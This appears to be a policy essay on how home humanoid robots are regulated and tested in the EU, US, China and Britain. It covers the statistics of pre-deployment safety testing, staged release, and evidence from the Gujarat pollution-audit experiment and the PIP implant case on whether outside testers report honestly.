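Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that a model that no longer learns still needs outside assessment, because the risk comes from learned behaviour, whenever the model learned it. Intertek would gain business if regulators agreed. The preamble gives this argument some support, since it justifies outside assessment partly by these systems' dependence on data and their opacity, which a fixed model shares. But the preamble also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out certain programmed functions. A fixed neural network no longer learns, but nobody programmed its behaviour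 in the usual sense, so it fits only half of this description.

The broader reading makes more sense for safety, because a child whom the robot fails to detect is in the same danger whether or not the network is still learning. The narrower reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and it would leave very few home humanoids needing assessment by a notified body.

The European Commission is writing a guide to the Regulation, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The four chapters endorsed in November cover other subjects, including cybersecurity and vibration. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding, so a maker and a regulator could still dispute the term in court.

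### Updates and new categories

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine must assess it again. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create enough danger to require new protective measures. The updates that a company like 1X plans for its robots would therefore usually not count, but the company must consider them in its original risk assessment. This resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, except that no authority has to accept the robot maker's plan.

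Without a new law, the Commission can add humanoids to the list of machines that a notified body must assess, although the European Parliament or the member states can object. It would have to find that humanoids pose a serious inherent risk and meet one of four further conditions. Humanoids seem to meet one of these, a lack of harmonised standards. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide that reviewed five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged mobile robots and found none had been published.

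Showing a serious risk would be harder. The Commission must consider accident data from at least the preceding four years, and hardly any home humanoids have been in use that long. It may also use other relevant information, such as test results, but makers hold most of those.

### Is a home humanoid a household appliance?

All of this assumes that the Machinery Regulation covers a home humanoid. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they already fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, as a washing machine with Wi-Fi does. NEO's maker could argue that a robot for household chores is an appliance too.

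The text doesn't settle whether robots that help people at home count as machinery, but there is a good argument that they do. The EU accepted ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, as a harmonised standard under the old machinery directive. It would have had little reason to do so if these robots were not machinery.

Lawmakers probably chose the word "appliance" with machines like dishwashers in mind. If a humanoid did count as one, its maker could itself assess the robot's physical safety under the radio equipment rules. Even a learned system for detecting people would then need no notified body under the Machinery Regulation.

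### How the AI Act now fits in

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets extra rules for "high-risk" AI, including some AI that performs safety functions in products. Under the original plan, a robot maker would have had to comply with both laws. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the overlap between the laws created "confusing and tangled requirements".

The EU removed most of the overlap in July 2026 with a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls this change a late and contentious addition to the amendments.

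According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. They must also reflect its duties to monitor a product after sale and report serious incidents. Incident reports would help fill the gap in injury records for humanoids, though the public might not see these reports.

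The new requirements will change what a maker has to show, but the amendments do not change which machines need a notified body. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a maker should not need a second assessment under the AI Act for its safety component. Until the new rules apply, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements cover AI in machines, and makers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply. This interim period could last more than 18 months.

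The amendments also narrow which AI systems count as safety components under the Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended solely for automation or convenience does not qualify. A robot's seller therefore has considerable influence over whether the stricter rules apply. A robot its maker describes as a household helper would probably fall outside them, even if it handles knives.

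### American law on consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve products before sale, but it can set compulsory standards. The maker of a product covered by one must certify that the product complies, based on tests or a reasonable testing programme. No such standard exists for AI-enabled home robots, so the maker of a humanoid does not have to issue a certificate. Federal law requires laboratory tests and approval before sale for the robot's Wi-Fi transmitter, but not for its arms. The maker can buy a transmitter that is already approved.

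The CPSC would find it hard to write a standard for humanoids soon. The law requires it to rely on a voluntary standard when that would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. Otherwise, the commission must show that a rule is reasonably necessary, that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would adequately reduce the risk. All of this is easier to show with injury data, but very little exists for home humanoids.

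Even good injury data may not lead to a safety rule. In 2003 the inventors of a table saw that stops when its blade touches skin asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such protection on all table saws. The commission estimated that saw blades injured around 30,000 Americans a year, but more than 20 years after the request it had not issued the rule.

The CPSC has stronger powers after a product is sold. A company must report to the commission within 24 hours of learning that its product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission can order a recall after a hearing, or go to court if the danger is imminent. Injured people can also sue under product liability law. These laws may remove a dangerous robot from the market, but probably after it has hurt someone.

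Children's products are the main exception to this reliance on makers. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and Congress responded the next year by requiring independent laboratory tests. The rule covers products intended primarily for children aged 12 or younger, so it applies to a small toy robot for a nine-year-old but not to a 30 kg household humanoid, even if the humanoid works in that child's bedroom.

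The rule for toys is strict about who runs the tests, but the tests cover hazards such as lead, sharp edges and small parts. A toy with an AI model could pass without the laboratory examining what the model might do.

### The import ban and the frontier AI bills

AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reports that the American government banned foreign-made humanoid robots in July 2026. The government based the ban on national security, not on evidence that foreign robots injure more people. It applies to foreign robots however well their makers have tested them, and it doesn't stop companies from selling untested American ones. It shouldn't affect the NEOs that 1X builds in its California factory. The ban does show that the government can keep a whole class of robots off the market.

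In late 2026, members of Congress put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations of these models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. The proposals cover models, so they would probably apply to a robot only if one of these advanced models planned or controlled its actions. A regulator could then block the model, but might not test how hard the robot's arm can hit someone. Many robots use smaller control models, which the evaluations might not cover.

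### China's nine proposed standards

China has moved further towards compulsory standards specifically for humanoids. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The public can comment from 3 to 9 December on whether to start the projects to develop them. The standards are not yet in force, so humanoids sold in China today do not have to meet them.

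The ethics standard has attracted the most attention. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes requirements for robots that work closely with people, such as in home care and childcare. A robot would have to make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and get the user's agreement before intimate physical contact. It would need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and it could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Other rules cover personal data and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot.

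Some of these requirements are much easier to test than others. An inspector can check the emotion switch in a minute, but finding out whether a robot encourages dependence might require following its users for months.

The ethics standard would do little to prevent physical accidents, such as a robot dropping a pan on someone. Two of the other proposals, on mechanical and electrical safety, are closer to the tests that ordinary machines must pass. Their value will depend on details that officials have yet to settle, such as limits on contact force and what the robot must do when it loses its balance.

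China has some national standards for humanoids, but not all are compulsory. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators recently approved six. One of them, on how robots perceive their surroundings, is coded GB/T, meaning it is recommended. Robot companies help write such standards. Daimon worked on the six approved ones, and Stan lists UBTech, Unitree and Agibot among those drafting the ethics standard. These companies know the machines well, but they also benefit from requirements their own robots can easily meet.

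If the nine standards become compulsory, Chinese law will prohibit the sale of robots that fail them, but makers may still do the testing themselves. China requires tests by designated laboratories for products on a separate certification list, and adding humanoids to that list would require another decision.

China's government is encouraging companies to put more robots to work. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a programme to build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 humanoids by the end of 2026. The article also reports a draft plan for at least 100 standards by 2028, including methods for testing what humanoids can do. Many robots may therefore be at work before the safety standards are finished.

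### Britain and the four systems compared

Great Britain still uses machinery rules from 2008, based on the directive that the EU is replacing. Makers assess most machines themselves, and the short list of machines that may need an outside body has no category for machine learning. A humanoid that counted as a household appliance would come under electrical or radio rules, which also let the maker assess its safety. Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules, so a learned safety system could need a notified body there but not in Great Britain. A 2025 Act lets British ministers update product rules, and they could use it to follow the EU.

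Perlo and colleagues describe "an alarming policy vacuum" around the safety of embodied AI. That fairly describes American consumer law before a robot goes on sale. It applies less well to the EU, which has detailed safety requirements but mostly relies on makers to decide whether their robots meet them. The table covers a home humanoid, with a toy robot for comparison. The EU rows apply from 20 January 2027.

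| Product and place | Who tests or assesses it | Against what | Power to refuse sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: most of the humanoid** | The maker | Machinery Regulation, or electrical and radio rules if it is an appliance | None beforehand; authorities can later order a recall or ban |
| **EU: learned safety function** | A notified body, if the robot is machinery and the function counts as self-evolving | Machinery Regulation | The notified body can withhold the certificate or approval needed for sale |
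| **US: humanoid** | The maker, as it chooses | No compulsory standard for home humanoids | No safety approval; the CPSC can later seek a recall or ban |
| **US: toy robot** | A CPSC-accepted laboratory | Safety rules for children's products | The maker may not certify or sell the toy unless it passes |
| **China: humanoid** | The maker, as it chooses | Nine compulsory standards proposed, none in force | None specific to humanoids yet |
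| **Great Britain: humanoid** | The maker | Machinery rules from 2008, or electrical and radio rules if it is an appliance | None beforehand; authorities can later order a recall or ban |

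## Can a test before deployment show that a general-purpose robot is safe?

From January 2027, EU notified bodies will be able to refuse approval to some robots with learned safety functions, but they will need evidence to justify a refusal. For an ordinary machine, a fairly short list of measurements provides most of that evidence. A general-purpose robot does whatever chores its owner asks for, so it can hurt people in many more ways. Most of these accidents should be rare, and showing that an accident is rare requires a very long test.

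### How many hours without an injury?

Let *R* be the rate of serious injuries per hour, and assume that every hour carries the same small risk. The chance of completing *n* hours with no injury is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is small. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R* needs a test so long that a robot with rate *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of completing it without an injury. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives:

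*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

To show with 95% confidence that injuries happen less than once in a given number of hours, the tester needs about three times that many hours without an injury, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied nearly the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before sale that the cars were safe enough, at least for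 deaths and injuries.

For a home robot, a reasonable target might be fewer than one serious injury per million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets it would take about 3 million hours of testing without a serious injury, or 100 robots running nonstop for 3.4 years. A single serious injury during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Even at one serious injury per million hours, 10,000 robots each working four hours a day would seriously injure about 15 people a year.

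The formula assumes that the robot stays the same throughout the test, that the test resembles real use, and that someone records every injury. It also assumes that each hour is independent of the others, which is doubtful for robots that share software. In April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, leaving cars stopped across the city, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

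Poor records can also make a robot look safer than it is. A monitor that stops a robot's arm near people can fail by stopping it needlessly or by not stopping it when it should, and only the second failure is likely to injure someone. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that records that don't separate the kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

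### What Waymo's mileage has changed

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but they are based on crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and anyone can download the data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million earlier miles.

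This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities it serves. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. The national death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so counting this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

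Waymo drove these miles after deployment, mostly on a commercial service, which supports Kalra and Paddock's view that the evidence could not have existed beforehand. The record also may not apply elsewhere. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and has no data from snowy cities.

### Too many kitchens to test

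The conditions a home robot will operate in are harder to map than a city. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only an object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. Each task still had hundreds of possible arrangements, and the team ran 2,331 trials on a real robot across three tasks. Researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task.

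Five more factors with three settings each, such as lighting and clutter, would turn 700 arrangements into about 170,000. Testers can reduce the work by choosing trials well. Liao and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the most informative arrangement to try next, which typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. This saving is useful but small compared with the number of possible kitchens. Their trials measured how well the robot did its task rather than whether it hurt anyone, and injuries should be much rarer than failed tasks.

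Testers of driverless cars often use libraries of difficult scenarios instead of waiting for such situations to occur on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this method needs a firmer statistical basis. If a car passes 1,000 scenarios, testers can estimate its failure rate only if they know how often each scenario occurs in traffic. Hardly anyone has collected such data for home robots.

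### Simulators and real robots

A simulator can test a robot in thousands of virtual kitchens overnight, but its results must match those of real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real robot arm. The researchers tested five control models on matching tabletop tasks, with 11,800 attempts in simulation and 1,115 on the real arm, and varied the lighting, layout, instructions or objects.

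They then checked whether each simulator ranked the five models in the same order as the real tests did. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The averages were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. After the researchers briefly trained the models in the best simulator, its correlation rose to 0.88.

A correct ranking may be good enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a regulator needs to know how often a particular robot fails. All five models could be ranked correctly and still be dangerous. Too much of the extra training can also teach a model to repeat fixed movements, which hides how badly it copes with anything new.

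In the real tests, unfamiliar objects caused the largest drop in performance. One of the three simulators did not test them at all.

### When an update changes the robot

If a maker updates its software every month, 100 robots running without pause log only 73,000 hours on each version. Even with no injuries, that can show only that the injury rate is below about 41 per million hours, a limit far above the target of one. Waymo combines the miles from many software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its total therefore describes the service over several years, and a bad new release would barely affect it at first.

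Evidence from an old version is still useful if engineers have good reason to think the new one is no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how useful, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In one example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its engineers are 80% confident that the next version is safer. The new version would still need to drive about 69 million miles before they could claim with 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers, because the earlier miles cannot remove their 20% doubt about the change.

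A move to new surroundings has a similar effect. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 trials in a new setting without a failure, and an assessor is then 84% confident that it meets its target. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raises that confidence only to about 90%, and further trials there would add very little.

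### The same movement with a sponge or a knife

A robot uses much the same movement to hand someone a sponge or a knife, so testing the movement alone cannot show whether the robot will use it safely. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that needed the same skill, one harmless and one dangerous. They trained a control model only on harmless tasks and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and safe substitutes for the hazards.

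The model completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed the mannequin something harmless in 89% of trials and something dangerous in 82%. In simulation, further training on harmless tasks made models better at the dangerous ones too.

A low completion rate on dangerous tasks can also be misleading. In simulation, the same model completed 33% of them but reached the point where harm was imminent in 61%, and often it had only bungled the last step. Counting only completed harm would therefore make a clumsy robot look cautious.

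When Chen and colleagues added examples of refusals to the training, dangerous completions on the real arm fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss of performance on the harmless tasks. A compulsory test might push makers to add such training. But in simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that looked or sounded alike. This suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise the test's hazards, so a regulator would need to keep some pairs secret.

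A robot can do the same task with the same objects safely or unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) gives the example of a robot putting a hammer into a bin that holds something fragile. Whether the hammer does damage depends on its path and where it settles, so a tester has to watch the whole movement, not just check that the hammer ended up in the bin.

### What tests can establish

The formula implies much shorter tests for failures that a tester can provoke. An emergency stop may be needed only once a year in a home, but a tester can press it every 30 seconds in a laboratory. The table gives the amount of failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence.

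| Claim | Testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency stop fails less than once in 1,000 uses | 3,000 stops | 25 hours, at one every 30 seconds |
| The arm hits a dummy hand in its path less than once in 100 attempts | 300 trials | 25 hours, at five minutes each |
| The robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours | 3.4 years with 100 robots |

Limits on force and speed are even easier to check. If a fixed circuit limits how hard an arm can push and how fast it can move, those limits apply no matter what the control model commands. A modest number of impact tests then covers every chore, though not every object the robot might hold.

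A reliable emergency stop doesn't guarantee that stopping is safe. Understanding AI reports that in November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and the car ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. A home robot that froze while gripping someone's hand would create the same problem, so testers should check how the robot lets go as well as how it stops.

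Physical measurements can reveal danger that a success rate doesn't show. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added eight checks to existing simulated tasks, including contact force, the tilt of a carried object and whether the arm hits itself. Fifteen control models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of its runs. Fan and colleagues warn that their limits are not certification thresholds, and their simulated scenes contain no people. A regulator could still use the same approach with limits set for people.

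Tests are also a good way to check whether an update has made a robot worse, because engineers can run the old and new versions through identical trials. This takes more trials than researchers usually run. If an update doubled the failure rate from 2% to 4%, engineers would need about 1,100 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 15 trials, each version would probably have no failures.

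### Building a safety case

Since no single test is enough, developers combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. For a kitchen robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe in homes without small children. Impact tests would support a claim about force, trials with dummies a claim about stopping near people, and paired tasks a claim about knives. The developer also has to explain why these claims together are enough to support the main one, and what could prove them wrong.

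Waymo says it uses this approach before releasing a new configuration of its driving system. Salako and Muhammad describe several standards that guide such work for cars. ISO 26262 covers faulty components, while ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence behind a safety case.

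Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the product approved. A developer can write a persuasive argument despite a gap in the evidence, and a reviewer may struggle to notice a hazard that the document never mentions. Still, a written argument gives the reviewer specific claims to challenge, which a list of test scores does not.

It is easier to show that a robot is safe when its operating domain is narrow. A robot that handles only laundry in homes without small children needs far fewer tests than one that cooks around toddlers. But the robot must also behave safely when it ends up outside its domain. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in a traffic lane, and a car trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres). The laundry robot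 would face a similar problem if a neighbour brought a toddler to visit.

The safety case should also list the tests the maker will repeat after an update. A small change might need only a comparison with the old version, while a new ability, such as cooking, would need new hazard tests and a revised safety argument. The FDA's change control plans already work roughly this way for medical software.

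### Releasing robots in stages

None of these methods shows that serious injuries occur as rarely as once in a million hours. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that safety engineers traditionally expect a product to be safe enough for mass production from the first unit. They doubt that practical tests can support this claim for systems that use machine learning. They would allow deployment when the expected risk is acceptable but uncertain, provided the developer quickly reduces the uncertainty using evidence from early operation.

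Utah is trying something similar in medicine. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments, Becker's Hospital Review reported. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. By the formula above, 100 patients without a serious error would show an error rate below 3%, and 500 would show a rate below 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for a short list of skin treatments, but far too little for a robot that can break bones.

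A robot scheme would need many more hours, but a growing fleet can supply them. In this illustration, each robot works four hours a day.

| Robots and supervision | Length | Hours logged | Injury rate shown at 95% confidence, if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, each with a person watching | 3 months | 36,000 | Below 83 per million hours |
| 1,000, with remote staff who can stop them | 6 months | 720,000 | Below 4.2 per million hours |
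| 10,000, with spot checks | 3 months | 3.6 million | Below 0.8 per million hours |

The fleet reaches the target within a year. If the robot were ten times too dangerous, the smallest fleet would probably injure nobody. The middle fleet would injure someone after about 100,000 hours on average, and the regulator could then stop the release. Selling 10,000 robots this dangerous at once would cause about 146 serious injuries in the first year.

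The figures are optimistic in some ways. If a supervisor prevents an injury by grabbing a knife from the robot, the maker must record a failure, or the robot will look safer in the early stages than it is. The robot should go back a stage after any major update. The regulator would also have to make companies report the hours their robots work. American robotaxi companies must report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the others had not published their mileage.

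Staged release also exposes people to a machine whose risk nobody knows yet. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives a reason to accept this with cars, since early deployment may help them improve faster and so save more lives overall. That argument is weaker for a robot that folds laundry, because its owners would mainly lose time if it were delayed. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence that home robots are safe before the first stage, and to begin with adults who have agreed to take part.

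### Could a certificate create false confidence?

If a test cannot show that a robot is safe, a certificate for passing it might do harm. Parents who would have watched an uncertified robot closely might leave a certified one alone with a child. A good score could easily mislead them. In Fan and colleagues' results, one model completed 97.6% of its tasks but broke a safety limit in 18% of its runs.

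Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully, and people might likewise supervise a robot less once it is certified. The seat-belt evidence against his argument is only partly reassuring, because wearing a seat belt doesn't free a driver from watching the road, while much of the appeal of a home robot is that nobody has to watch it. No one seems to have directly measured how certificates affect the way people supervise robots.

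A "certified safe" label would be false for any home humanoid today. A certificate could instead list the software version and settings it covers, the number of trials and failures, and what nobody has tested. It could also lapse when the maker changes the robot beyond an agreed limit. Few buyers would read the whole certificate, so the most important restrictions, such as keeping the robot away from small children, should be marked on the robot and preferably built into its software.

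Buyers would not necessarily be more careful without a certificate, because they would still see the maker's advertising. The danger of false confidence is a good reason to limit what a certificate says and to keep monitoring robots after sale, but not to skip a 25-hour test that could find a faulty emergency stop.

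## Would outside testers give more honest results?

A certificate that lists every trial and failure is useful only if the tester reports them accurately. Even an outside tester may not do so if the maker chooses and pays it, because reporting a failure could lose it business. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

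Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

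Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 of these for the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
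- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges came unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half received 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

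Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports in each group with the colleges' measurements.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
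| Airborne particles: the colleges' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the last two rows show that some auditors were still making up convenient numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

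Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A few extreme readings account for part of the effect, and capping them shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

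In January 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the research.

### Which change mattered most?

The experiment cannot show which change caused most of the effect, because the plants in the new system received all the changes at once. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

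The changes probably also depend on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the extra money and invent the readings as before. Checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking readings.

The evidence for two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. Under the ordinary system, auditors whose plants had recently been checked also became more accurate at other plants. Both findings suggest that checking auditors matters, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. A government that copied only the random assignment could not count on the same results.

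### What may not carry over to robots

Gujarat's ordinary audit system was unusually bad. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that it produced unreliable information. A well-run product laboratory is probably more honest to begin with, so changing who pays it may make less difference.

Checking a tester is also harder when the result depends on luck. If a robot fails 5% of the time, an honest laboratory has an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials and about a 10% chance of seeing five or more. A regulator comparing two such reports might wrongly suspect the laboratory that reported no failures of hiding them. Pollution readings vary too, so Duflo and colleagues averaged the differences across nine pollutants. A robot regulator could look at a laboratory's record over many products. Across 20 such robots, each tested 50 times, an honest laboratory should see about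 50 failures and would almost never see as few as 25. The regulator could also have someone else score recordings of the same trials.

Random assignment works best when there are many testers with similar skills. In the experiment's first year, all 42 participating audit firms were certified to take the same standard measurements. A country might have only two or three laboratories able to test a humanoid's control model, and each would need time to learn how a new robot works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive for an auditor to get to know a client.

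Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was willing to punish bad results. A laboratory's report on a dangerous robot would achieve much less if nobody could stop the sale.

### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

A certifier can also fail without inventing results. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*. From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a silicone gel not approved for that use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the health ministry advised the women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

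PIP chose its own notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, as EU law allowed. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the design of the implants and make periodic inspections. It could also visit without warning and test implants, but the law did not expressly require either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never had the implants themselves inspected during that time.

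PIP's purchasing records showed that the company bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, explains that PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the figures for the approved gel unchanged. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department and missed the discrepancy. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the French courts concluded that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud.

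TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP deceived the company through a sophisticated fraud, and that the company's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. French criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. But an auditor who compared how much gel PIP bought with how many implants it made would have seen that something was wrong.

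In their civil rulings, French courts faulted TÜV for a lack of vigilance, not for protecting a client. Paying TÜV from a central pool might therefore have changed little if it had still announced its visits and left the implants untested. TÜV certified PIP through a procedure called full quality assurance, which left the testing to PIP. The Machinery Regulation's procedure of the same name will likewise leave testing to robot makers.

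### How the courts and EU law responded

A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it two years later, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's decision in 2018, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

In another set of claims, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable in 2021. The court's statement, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), says it accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not prove they had the certified model. TÜV had to pay each successful claimant €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV was at fault but cancelled much of the rest of the ruling. The appeal court had held TÜV responsible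 for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002. A court in Lyon then had to reconsider the claims.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out that national courts would still decide liability under their own differing rules. German courts had twice rejected a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient in that case, before it reached the EU court. Someone hurt by a certified robot could likewise find that their right to compensation depends on the country where they sue.

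The case heavily influenced the EU's new medical device rules, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). As adopted, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a surprise audit at least every five years, during which the notified body must test a sample of devices. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the materials bought match the number of products made, the comparison that would have caught PIP. A lead auditor should not normally work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, but the manufacturer still picks the notified body.

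A similar check for robots would be to buy one from a shop and confirm that its parts and software match the version the laboratory tested.

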